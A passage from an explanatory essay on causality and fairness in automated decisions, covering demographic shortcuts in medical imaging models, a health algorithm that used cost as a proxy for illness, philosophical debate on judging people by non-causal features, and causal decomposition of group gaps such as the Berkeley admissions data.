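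A network that can detect race might use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes how such shortcuts arise. The disease and another characteristic both leave traces in the image, and a confounder makes the two correlate in the training data. The network can then predict the disease partly from the traces of the other characteristic. The metal token on the pneumonia X-rays was a shortcut of this kind, with the hospital as the confounder. Race, sex or age can become shortcuts in the same way if, for example, a hospital's older patients are also its sickest.

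The largest study of this possibility, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, twelve settings and three random starting points.

To measure how much demographic information each of these networks contained, the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier to predict attributes such as age and sex from its internal features. They measured unfairness by comparing how often the network declared sick patients healthy in different groups, since this error delays treatment. Networks that contained more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups. The reported correlations ranged from 0.59, for sex and collapsed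 lungs, to 0.82, for age and the label "no finding". Some gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points.

These correlations suggest that the networks use demographic shortcuts but don't prove it, because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a network may contain information without using it for the diagnosis. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reviews earlier tests in which networks trained to diagnose a disease contained about as much racial information as a network trained on everyday photographs, whose training gave no reason to link race with disease. It concludes that the diagnostic networks had learned a racial shortcut to a minor degree, if at all. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) adds, citing other earlier work, that removing demographic information from a network's features doesn't guarantee fair behaviour.

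Several training methods reduced the gaps in Boston with little loss of overall accuracy. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate on X-rays from other hospitals, but fairness often did not carry over. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston had larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship between the gaps was positive but weak. One network trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly declared women and men healthy at almost the same rate there, but in Boston the rate was 3.2 points higher for women.

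Yang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a network when the developer can't see data from the new hospital. They tested the rules across 42 combinations of hospital data, task and attribute. Choosing the network with the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This fits the idea that demographic shortcuts are fragile, although the networks could also have differed in other ways.

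### Reversing the correlation

A more direct way to find out whether a network uses a shortcut is to test it on data where the correlation is reversed. Suppose sex matches the diagnosis in 90% of training cases but only 10% of test cases. A network that looked only at sex would be right 90% of the time on data like the training set and 10% on the reversed data. A network that ignored sex should do about equally well on both.

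Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind in *MIMM-X*. In one, a network learned to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from X-rays selected so that the condition correlated with the patient's sex. Accuracy was 85.4% on new X-rays with the same correlation, 71.5% with no correlation, and 57.4% with the correlation reversed. When the condition correlated with both sex and age in the training data, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 42.6%, which is worse than chance. In a third test, a network had to tell younger people from older ones by their brain scans, and the training data linked age to sex and to the study that supplied the scan. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 27.2%.

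These networks were clearly using the shortcuts. But Fay and colleagues had deliberately introduced very strong correlations, so we can't infer from the results how much a network trained on an ordinary hospital's records would depend on sex. Müller and Berens found that reliance on a shortcut depended on the strength of the confounding in the training data.

Both teams also tested remedies. For pleural effusion and sex, showing the network more examples of rare combinations, such as women with the condition when most cases were men, brought the results to 74.2% with the original correlation and 69.4% with the reversed one. Fay and colleagues' method splits the network's internal features into separate parts for the disease and the other characteristics, and penalises any information they share. It scored 81.7% and 70.2%. Müller and Berens got the best results by combining the two approaches.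 All these methods need someone to name the suspected shortcut in advance, which is easy for sex but was not for a metal token.

### Equal ranking, unequal errors

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) asked whether models are worse at recognising disease in some racial groups, or whether something else explains the difference in errors. They tested 117 chest X-ray models, built from nine existing image networks and covering 13 findings, at two American hospitals that record race.

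The pneumonia networks' scores measured how well the networks ranked sick patients above healthy ones, not their errors at a threshold. The hospital treats a result above the threshold as positive, and the threshold is normally the same for everyone.

A model can rank patients equally well in two groups but have different error rates in each. In a hypothetical example, the first group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of −1 for healthy patients and 1 for sick ones. If the model flags everyone who scores above 0, it will flag 16% of the healthy patients and 84% of the sick. In a second group, where everyone's score is 0.5 higher, it will flag 31% of the healthy and 93% of the sick. In both groups, a random sick patient has a higher score than a random healthy one 92% of the time.

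Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar pattern. Within each hospital, none of the 117 models had a statistically significant difference in ranking between racial groups. Yet in one hospital, 107 models had significantly different false positive rates (the share of healthy X-rays flagged) between groups. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points, compared with about 4 expected by chance. In the other hospital, 54 models differed significantly, and the median gap was 6 points, compared with about 3 by chance. Groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed cases. Among patients under 40 in the first hospital, the typical model flagged 13% of healthy Hispanic patients and 28% of healthy White patients, but it caught 50% of the Hispanic patients who had the finding and 70% of the White patients who did.

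The models may still use racial shortcuts. If a model added 0.5 to the score of every patient whose X-ray resembled those of one racial group, it would produce the pattern in the invented example. The order of patients within the group would stay the same, and only the errors at the threshold would change. Other causes could produce the pattern too, such as healthy patients in one group having more conditions that look like the finding. Among patients of similar age with the same type of X-ray, 88 of the 117 models still had significant differences in false positives, so age and X-ray type can't be the whole explanation. Lotfinia and colleagues say that their tests don't identify a cause.

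Another experiment used a network with random internal weights and a simple classifier trained on top. The difference in false positives between the groups was about the same as for the other networks, so the groups can differ even when the network has had no earlier training. The classifier did learn from the hospitals' labels, though, and could have used any traces of race that survived in the random features as a shortcut.

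The lack of a significant difference in ranking is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the tests could easily have missed modest differences. In the first hospital, a typical test needed a difference of about 0.08 in the ranking score to reach significance. The median difference was 0.06, and chance alone would give about 0.05.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones from Boston. Yang and colleagues measured differences in errors at a threshold, which can be large even when ranking is equal. Their strongest correlations also involved age, and Lotfinia and colleagues did find significant differences in ranking between age groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models.

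Pooling data from several hospitals can be misleading. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined all their patients, 40 models showed a significant racial difference in ranking that did not appear within either hospital. About three quarters of the Black patients in the test data came from one hospital and a similar share of the Asian patients came from the other, so a difference between the hospitals looked like a difference between races. In data like this, a model that uses the hospital as a shortcut is also using a proxy for race.

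The practical suggestion is to examine each group's threshold before retraining a model. This takes much less work than retraining, but Lotfinia and colleagues did not test it, and separate thresholds would require the hospital to use a patient's race in the decision. If a shortcut causes the shift, the size of the shift may also differ at another hospital, which would then need different thresholds.

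### Cost in place of illness

The third route to unfairness is training a model to predict the wrong target. The model can predict that target accurately for every group and still be unfair, even without a proxy for race or a fragile correlation.

The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

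The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and its developers treated the predicted cost as a measure of need. The predictions were about equally accurate for both races, so an auditor who checked only the costs would have found nothing wrong. At the median score, for instance, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients' care $4,995.

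The difference appeared when the researchers looked at health. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients with a given score also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. The explanation is that with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distance, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors could each reduce the care that people receive. The causal structure is roughly:

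illness → cost of care ← access to care ← race

Suppose that each chronic condition adds $1,800 to a patient's annual costs (an invented figure) and that Black patients cost $1,800 less than equally sick White patients. A Black patient with five conditions then costs the same as a White patient with four, so a ranking based on perfect cost predictions gives them the same priority.

Illness causes spending, so the correlation between illness and cost is not spurious. Adding race to the features would not have helped here as it did for the red-car insurer. The predictions already matched the later costs of both groups, so race could have improved them very little, and any improvement would have been in predicting cost, which was the wrong target.

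Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by simulation, replacing the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the proportion of patients in the programme who would be Black, not the proportion of Black patients who would get into it. The result depends on measuring need by the number of chronic conditions, and on using conditions that no one could have known with certainty in advance.

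A developer can only change what the model predicts. The researchers therefore trained three new models on the same kind of data, still without race, and compared the patients in the top 3% of scores:

| What the model predicts | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
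| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the model worse at finding the most expensive patients, which matters if the programme is meant to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase some kinds of spending, so total cost was a questionable target even for saving money.

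Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but they seem to have done little to pick out the sicker patients among those with similar scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

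The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Using the same features and training method with a new target, which combined predicted health with predicted cost, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers were working with the manufacturer on a version for general use.

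The number of recorded chronic conditions is a better target than cost, but it may still understate, to a lesser degree, the needs of the patients whom the cost measure overlooked. Most chronic conditions enter a patient's record only after a doctor diagnoses them, and people with less access to care get fewer diagnoses. Laboratory results are less prone to this distortion, but only for patients who have had the tests.

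In other fields there may be no better measurement to switch to. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that wants to predict crime and has only arrest records. Because of segregated housing, race affects where people live, and police make more arrests in neighbourhoods where there are more police. A resident with no arrest record may have committed crimes without getting caught. Suppose offending, U, averages 0 in two racial groups, but heavier policing adds 0.5 to the recorded arrests of one of them:

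recorded arrests = U + 0.5 × A

A model that predicts arrests perfectly will predict 0.5 more for the heavily policed group, even though its members offend no more than anyone else. Better predictions closed the gap between groups for the red-car insurer, but here they will reproduce it in full, and the city has no record of undetected crimes to correct it with.

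## Whether it is unfair to judge people by a non-cause

Many people object when a characteristic that has no effect on an outcome counts against someone. Insurance Journal's *Insurance credit scoring plagued with fundamental problems* (2006) raises this objection to insurers' use of credit scores. It accepts that people with low scores make more and larger claims, but asks whether the things that lower a score also cause losses. It compares insurers to someone who infers a brain tumour from a headache, although headaches have many other causes.

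The complaint can be written as an argument:

1. An insurer charges a person more because of a feature X, such as a low credit score.
2. X correlates with the target (here, the cost of future claims) but does not cause it.
3. A feature that does not cause the target gives no proper reason to burden a person.
4. It is unfair to burden someone without a proper reason.
5. So it is unfair to charge this person more.

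The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them is open to question.

The "because of" in premise 1 has two readings. We could change this person's value of X and run the same model again, or we could remove X, retrain the model and see what the person would pay. Binkyte and colleagues describe a legal test of the second kind for a lender that counts where applicants live. The test is whether the same people would have got their loans if the system had ignored their addresses. The two readings can lead to different answers. In the earlier example of the bank whose clerks charged non-White applicants more, changing an applicant's race in the model would save them 2 units. But if the bank deleted race and retrained the model, an applicant from a poor enough postcode would pay as much as before.

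Premise 2 is almost trivially true of credit scores, because a score cannot itself cause an insurance claim. But being short of money might both lower someone's score and lead them to put off repairs, in which case the score is a sign of something that does cause claims. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3.

Premise 4 has exceptions too. A school with one place left and two equally good applicants can toss a coin, even though this burdens the loser for reasons unrelated to them.

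### Signs that are not causes

A positive test doesn't cause an infection, but it is a good reason to ask someone to stay at home. A headache doesn't cause a tumour either, though a tumour can cause a headache. Diagnosing a tumour from a headache is a mistake because tumours are rare and headaches are common, which makes the headache weak evidence.

Missed payments are a similar case in lending. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 borrowers are in financial difficulty. Of these, 80% miss a payment this year and 50% default next year. Of the other 900, 5% miss a payment and 2% default. Suppose also that missing a payment does not itself affect whether a borrower defaults. In total, 125 people miss a payment, and about 41 of them (33%) default. Of the 875 who pay on time, about 27 (3%) default. Erasing the missed payments from the records would not prevent any defaults, yet few people would call it unfair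 for a bank to consider them.

Someone could try to save premise 3 by allowing effects of the target as well as causes. That would cover the positive test but not the missed payment, which isn't an effect of next year's default but shares a cause with it, financial difficulty. If we also allow features that share a cause with the target, we have to allow car colour in the red-car example, where aggression leads people both to buy red cars and to have accidents. Car colour differs from missed payments in that race also affects who buys a red car, but premise 3 doesn't mention what else affects the feature.

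### Causes that seem unfair to use

Under this argument, using a real cause can still be unfair, but people who ask for causal evidence often hope that it would settle whether a decision is fair. Suppose employers discriminate against one group, so that 15% of its members are out of work compared with 5% of other people, and losing their wages makes people default. Unemployment is then a real cause of default, because giving an applicant a job would lower the risk. But a bank that refuses everyone who is out of work will turn away three times as large a share of the group that employers have already wronged as of other people.

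The bank could reply that the employers are to blame, and that lending to someone without wages might leave them worse off. This is a serious reply, but it is about who should bear the harm from an injustice, and showing that unemployment causes default doesn't settle that question.

Binkyte and colleagues give an example of two causal paths that have the same structure but should be judged differently. An applicant's political beliefs affect both their home address and their record of community service, and an employer's decision depends on both. Binkyte and colleagues think the employer could defend a difference in hiring that comes from community service, which is a good indication of suitability for the job, but not one that comes from addresses.

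### Thomson's causal account of evidence

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson developed a more careful causal requirement for use in courts. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986), she imagines a Mrs Smith who swerves into a parked car to avoid a weaving taxi. It is too dark to see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab operated six out of ten cabs in town that night. A civil court only has to find it more probable than not that Red Cab was responsible, and the probability is 0.6. Most people are still uncomfortable with making the company pay.

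The gatecrasher case, from Jonathan Cohen's work in the 1970s, raises the same problem. In Blome-Tillmann's version, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, 1,000 people are in the seats at a rodeo but only 300 paid. John was in the seats, and he can't prove that he paid because the organisers issued no tickets. The probability that he gatecrashed is 0.7. If that were enough, the organisers could win against everyone there, including the 300 who paid. But a court would probably find against John if a police officer testified to seeing him climb the fence, even if the testimony also made it only about 70% likely that he gatecrashed.

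Thomson suggests that the figures lack an appropriate causal connection with what the court has to decide. She describes three kinds of evidence that would have one:

- A witness says the cab looked red. Its being red would explain why it looked red.
- Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, which turned into a drunken brawl. The party would explain why one of its cabs caused the accident.
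- A red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on, and its driver seemed drunk. Drunkenness would explain both crashes.

Thomson's requirement is much weaker than premise 3, since effects, causes and common causes all qualify. It allows symptoms, missed payments and some statistics. If the racial mix of a company's workforce is very different from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant. John's presence in the seats does not meet the requirement, because whether he paid or gatecrashed, the explanation would be that he wanted to see the rodeo and got in.

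Thomson's concern is that a verdict could be true only by luck. She doesn't claim that causally connected evidence makes guilt more probable, since eyewitnesses are often unreliable. Suppose Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. His friend Alfred can be 95% sure that Bert will lose, but doesn't know it. If Alfred says "I know you are going to lose" and Bert throws his tickets away, Bert has a right to complain even if he would have lost. A jury likewise invites others to act on its word, so Thomson thinks it needs something that guarantees the truth of its verdict.

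### Objections to Thomson

Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, collects the main objections. One is that Thomson never says what she means by causation. *Proof Paradoxes* tries to fix this by using the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation.

A harder objection is that a bare statistic can have a causal connection with guilt. In Blome-Tillmann's example, Hannah is the first to climb the fence, and hundreds of people copy her. The organisers later pick her at random and sue her on the 70% figure alone. Her gatecrashing helped to cause that figure, but the case against her seems no better than the case against John. The connection can also run the other way, if someone gatecrashes because they see so many others doing it. For this version, Gardiner suggests the reply that the crowd caused the offence by giving the person a motive or some cover, whereas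 the statistic supports guilt only by showing that most people there were guilty. Thomson could require the causal connection to be the reason the evidence supports the charge.

Mistaken verdicts also pose a problem. If the defendant is innocent, there was no guilt to cause the evidence, so it seems the court never had the right kind of evidence, however many honest witnesses testified. But a court can convict an innocent person on strong evidence without acting improperly. Thomson could require only that guilt would explain the evidence if the defendant were guilty. That seems right, but it gives up the guarantee, since innocence might explain the evidence too. In Gardiner's example, a witness vaguely remembers that the attacker wore sandals. The sandals may well have caused the memory, but such a vague memory doesn't guarantee anything.

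In *Just Probabilities*, Lee-Stronach (2023) keeps Thomson's causal analysis and uses formal methods of causal inference to argue that standards of proof are probability thresholds, but that working out the right probability takes more than statistics.

Even if all these objections have answers, Thomson's account gives little support to a ban on non-causal features in lending or insurance. Ross, in *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*, points out that individuals can act on a belief that something is probably true, whereas a court must either find against someone or not. An insurer who charges for a 7% risk of an accident doesn't have to assert that the driver will have one. The worry about lucky verdicts therefore hardly applies to the insurer, though it applies better to a system that labels people as fraudsters.

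The requirement would also exclude very little, because when a correlation is stable and not due to chance or to how someone selected the data, usually one variable causes the other or both share a cause. Postcodes would meet the requirement wherever poverty influences both where people live and whether they default.

### Other accounts of the wrong

If the lack of a causal link is not what makes these decisions unfair, four other accounts could explain the unfairness: lack of control, arbitrariness, the compounding of past injustice, and needless error. None of them requires a feature to cause the target, though two depend on what caused the feature.

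**Lack of control.** Luck egalitarians hold that people should answer for their choices but should not be disadvantaged by circumstances they didn't choose. It therefore matters whether a person's choices affect the feature used to judge them. This account can accept judging drivers by the colour of their cars, which they choose, even though colour doesn't cause accidents. It can also object to judging people by an inherited disorder, since nobody chooses one, even though the disorder does cause illness.

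Gardiner discusses a related argument about incentives by David Enoch and colleagues. They argue that if the evidence against you would be the same whatever you did, the law of evidence gives you no reason to behave well. Similarly, a driver whose premium depends on car colour can lower it by buying a blue car but not by driving carefully. A record of missed payments, however, depends on how people behave. Gardiner replies that people have other reasons to obey the law, such as guilt and the fear of getting hurt. Drivers have those reasons too, so the loss of incentive may be small.

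A decision is arbitrary if there is no good reason behind it. A loan refusal based on a chance correlation fits this description. But a correlation that holds up in new data does give a lender a reason. Calling a decision based on it arbitrary just because the correlation isn't causal assumes premise 3 instead of supporting it.

One complaint is that the decision compounds a past injustice, by adding a further loss for someone who has the feature because of that injustice. The relevant causal link is between the injustice and the feature. This complaint explains the unemployment case, in which the feature is a real cause of default. It also fits the health programme that used cost in place of illness, to the extent that unjust barriers to care had kept Black patients' costs down. It doesn't explain the red-car case, unless an injustice led one group to prefer red cars.

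On one account, a decision-maker can wrong people by making mistakes that would be easy to avoid. This account needs no causal premise, and it often counts against a ban on non-causal features. Nastl and Hardt found that models restricted to causal features predicted less well on all 16 tasks they compared. Causal knowledge can still help a developer see that a correlation may not hold in other settings.

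The distribution of errors seems to matter as well as their number. Ross mentions two arguments against relying on statistics about race or sex in court. Doing so might form part of an oppressive pattern, or it might expose some groups to an unfairly high risk of mistaken conviction. The distribution of errors explains the red-car case better than any of the four accounts does alone. The insurer overestimates one racial group's risk and underestimates everyone else's, which would be just as objectionable if car colour did have a small effect on accidents.

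### What people think is fair

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people in the United States about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of offending and helps judges make decisions about bail. Respondents considered ten kinds of information that the tool uses, from current charges to school grades. They rated on a seven-point scale how fair it was to use each one, and whether it had each of eight properties. The researchers then estimated how much each extra point on a property multiplied the odds that a person would call the feature fair, holding the other ratings constant:

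| Property of the feature | Odds of "fair" multiplied by |
|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| It can cause the person to breach bail | 1.29 |
| It is possible to assess it reliably | 1.27 |
| The person can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| It is private | 0.95 |
| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |
| Using it can harm legally protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Belonging to a protected group can cause it | 1.03 (not significant) |

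Whether a feature causes the outcome mattered to people, but much less than whether it is relevant. Four extra points for causation would multiply the odds by about 2.8, only slightly more than one extra point for relevance would. This may understate the importance of causation. If people judge a feature relevant because they think it causes the outcome, relevance is a mediator, and holding it constant hides part of causation's effect. In a pilot survey where people picked their own reasons, they cited relevance in 74% of responses, and causing the outcome and reliability in more than 40% each.

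The judgements about particular features also fit badly with premise 3. Among the 196 respondents from an online work platform, 94% thought it fair to use the defendant's own criminal history (the example question was how often the person had violated parole). A past violation, like a missed payment, is plausibly more a sign of what leads people to breach bail than a cause of the breach. But 67% thought it unfair to use the criminal history of family and friends. Most respondents judged five of the ten features unfair, although none of the ten recorded race or sex.

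People disagreed a lot about the causal questions. The online workers' agreement on whether a feature causes the outcome was below 0.5 for all ten features, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Yet a single formula predicted from a person's own ratings whether they would call a feature fair, with about 88% accuracy. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in similar ways but disagree about the facts, though they expect the formula's weights to differ in other settings. A survey can't show that this shared reasoning is correct. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, counts six studies of how people judge the features that algorithms use.

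### What insurance rules require

According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Correlation versus Causation* (2022), American actuaries should choose characteristics linked to the outcomes they expect under Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12, but it is "not necessary to establish that the risk characteristics are causal". The Academy adds that there are well-established techniques for finding correlations with insurance losses, but no accepted way to establish causation when classifying risks.

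That standard is under some pressure because insurers can now build models that use thousands of variables. The American Academy of Actuaries' *An Actuarial View of Correlation and Causation* (2022) acknowledges that many of these variables may have little intuitive relationship to the risk of a claim, and that the public and regulators worry about unfair discrimination.

The state regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), came closer to a causal requirement in a draft white paper on predictive models. The draft asked modellers to "go beyond correlation and document their basic, causal understanding" of how variables relate to risk. The quotation comes from *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, in which the insurers' trade body NAMIC attacks the draft, arguing that a white paper cannot impose such a requirement and that existing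 law provides no basis for it.

The white paper initially guided the NAIC's reviews of insurers' models. But the NAIC's (2025) staff manual for those reviews disclaims any regulatory authority, and the staff do not recommend that a state accept or reject a variable. Describing a causal understanding is also much easier than proving causation. An insurer that wanted to use car colour could say that aggressive drivers like red cars.

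## Dividing a gap between groups into causal and non-causal parts

Accusations of discrimination often start with a difference between two groups' results. In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. These totals, from DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, aren't enough to identify what caused the gap. Admissions staff may have preferred men, men and women may have applied to different departments, or the cause may have been something else that correlates with sex.

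In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) illustrate the problem with two invented admissions processes, each with a gap of 14 percentage points in favour of men. In one, the university ignores sex. Its science departments admit 80% of applicants and its arts departments 10%, and 70% of men but only 50% of women apply to science, so the university admits 59% of men and 45% of women. In the other, the university ignores the department and adds 14 percentage points to every man's chance of admission. Someone who knew only the size of the gap couldn't tell which process produced it.

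Berkeley's records also show where people applied. University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications:

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
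| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

The overall gap here is about 14 points, larger than the gap for the whole university, yet four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

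We can calculate what the overall admission rates would be if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions. Using the proportions for all 4,526 applicants, the University of Pennsylvania calculation gives 39% for men and 43% for women. This adjustment changes a 14-point gap in favour of men into a 4-point gap in favour of women.

The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier drug example, where splitting the patients by sex reversed the result. But sex was a confounder there, so the adjusted figures gave the drug's whole effect. Department is a mediator here, because sex influences where people apply and that influences whether they get in. Holding department fixed removes the part of sex's effect that passes through it, so whether to do this depends on which part we want to measure.

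### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let A be a protected attribute with values 0 and 1, M a mediator and Y the outcome. Y(1) is the outcome a person would have had if A had been 1, and M(1) is the value their mediator would have had. Y(1, M(0)) mixes the two settings: A is 1, but the mediator has the value it would have had if A had been 0. E[…] means the average over everyone. In this notation, the effects that Binkyte and colleagues define are:

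| Effect | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] | How much the average outcome changes if A changes from 0 to 1 and everything that depends on A responds |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)] | How much it changes if A changes but the mediator stays as it would have been with A = 0 |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)] | How much it changes if A stays at 0 but the mediator becomes what it would have been with A = 1 |
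| Path-specific effect | E[Y(1 along the chosen path, 0 along the others)] − E[Y(0)] | How much it changes if the change in A passes along one path only |

In the Berkeley admissions data, let A be 0 for women and 1 for men, and suppose for now that there are no confounders. The natural direct effect compares the women's actual admission rate with the rate they would have had if they had applied to the same departments but the university had treated them as men. Applying the men's admission rate in each department to the women's choices of department gives 30%, the same as the women's actual rate, so the natural direct effect is about zero.

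If men had kept their own choices of department but the university had treated them as women, 51% would have got in instead of 45%. This difference is mostly due to department A, which admitted women at a much higher rate than men. It received 31% of the men's applications and only 6% of the women's, so its higher admission rate for women has a much larger effect when we use the men's choices. The direct effect of sex in these departments is therefore zero, 4 points or 7 points in favour of women, depending on whether we use the women's choices, everyone's or the men's.

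For the same reason, the direct and indirect effects in the table don't always add up to the total effect. If women had applied to the same departments as the men and kept their own admission rates, 51% would have got in, so the natural indirect effect is 21 points. But the total effect is 14 points and the direct effect is zero. The effects do add up if we measure the indirect effect among applicants whom the university treats as men. Of these, 45% would get in with the men's choices of department and 30% with the women's, a difference of 14 points before rounding.

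All of this assumes that nothing else affects both the choice of department and admission. If stronger students chose different departments, department would be a collider, and holding it fixed could create a correlation between sex and ability. Binkyte and colleagues mention that a woman who applies for a technical subject may be more motivated than the average man who does, because she has had to go against social expectations. If the women who applied to department A were much better qualified than the men, its higher admission rate for women would not show that it favoured them. The table doesn't include qualifications, so it can't rule this out.

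### A gap of seven points

The parts are easier to separate in a linear model. Suppose an employer gives each candidate a hiring score, Y. Let A be 1 for conservatives and 0 for liberals, M a measure of community service, and Z a measure of socio-economic status. As in an example from Binkyte and colleagues, status is a confounder: richer people tend to be more conservative, and they can also afford better training, which raises their score. The equations (with invented numbers) are:

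Y = 2A + 3M + 4Z

M = A + noise

The noise averages 0 in both groups, and the average of Z is 0.5 higher among conservatives. The gap between the groups' average scores is therefore

2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 7

If everyone's A changed from 0 to 1, each score would rise by 2 points directly. M would also rise by 1, adding another 3 points. The total effect is 5, made up of a natural direct effect of 2 and a natural indirect effect of 3. The remaining 2 points of the gap are non-causal, or spurious in the statistical sense, because changing someone's political beliefs would not change their socio-economic status in this model.

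If there are several mediators, we can divide the indirect effect further. Suppose the 3 points come from two mediators, community service and home address, and conservatives average 1 unit higher on each because of their beliefs. If a unit of service adds 2 points and a unit of address adds 1, the path-specific effects are 2 points through service and 1 through address. This division gets harder if one mediator affects the other. Binkyte and colleagues give the example of race affecting hiring through both social status and education. Since status probably affects education too, we can't estimate a separate effect for each from data, even if both are recorded.

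The size of the direct effect also depends on what the employer recorded. If it hadn't recorded community service or address, those 3 points would look like part of the direct effect, which would then be 5. If it had recorded the mediators but not socio-economic status, the direct effect would appear to be 4. "Direct" only means that an effect doesn't pass through any of the mediators in the model, so a large direct effect doesn't prove that anyone looked at the protected attribute.

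### Proxies and resolving variables

We can't tell from the size of each part whether it is unfair. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposes labelling the variables that A affects. A resolving variable, which Binkyte and colleagues call an explaining variable, is one that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Kilbertus and colleagues use "proxy" in a narrower sense, for a variable that A affects and that we think should not influence the decision. Both kinds have the same position in the causal graph, so the analyst has to choose the label.

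The labels support two tests. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptical view, every path from A to the decision is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. On the benevolent view, only paths through a proxy are a problem. In the Berkeley case, a sceptic who accepts choice of department as a resolving variable would object only to the direct path.

Suppose we label community service as resolving and home address as a proxy. On the sceptic's view, the direct 2 points of the 7-point hiring gap and the 1 point through address are both objectionable. On the benevolent view, only the 1 point is objectionable, because the direct path contains no proxy. That seems far too lenient, but Kilbertus and colleagues point out that a decision-maker usually responds to signs of a protected attribute, such as a name or appearance, rather than to the attribute itself. If we add those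 signs to the graph and label them as proxies, the 2 points are objectionable on the benevolent view as well.

A path can contain both a proxy and a resolving variable. Suppose race affects where a child lives, the neighbourhood affects the child's school grades, and an employer hires on grades. If we label the neighbourhood a proxy and grades a resolving variable, the sceptical test accepts this path and the benevolent test rejects it, which is the opposite of what their names suggest. Binkyte and colleagues would accept it, since they hold that one explaining variable is enough to justify a whole path. This seems too lenient, because it would let an employer excuse any effect of segregated housing that shows up in grades.

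Once we have chosen a proxy, the requirement is that intervening on it makes no difference to the distribution of predictions:

P(Ŷ | do(proxy = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(proxy = p′)) for all values p and p′.

Deleting the proxy from the model's inputs may not achieve this. Suppose a bank wants to ignore the wealth of an applicant's postcode, W, but use their savings, S, and that

S = A + 2W + noise

A model that uses only savings (S) still responds to postcode (W), because a richer postcode raises savings. Kilbertus and colleagues solve this by giving the model both variables and making it predict from S − 2W. If W rises by 1, S rises by 2 and the two changes cancel. A still affects the prediction through its other routes to savings, which the benevolent view allows.

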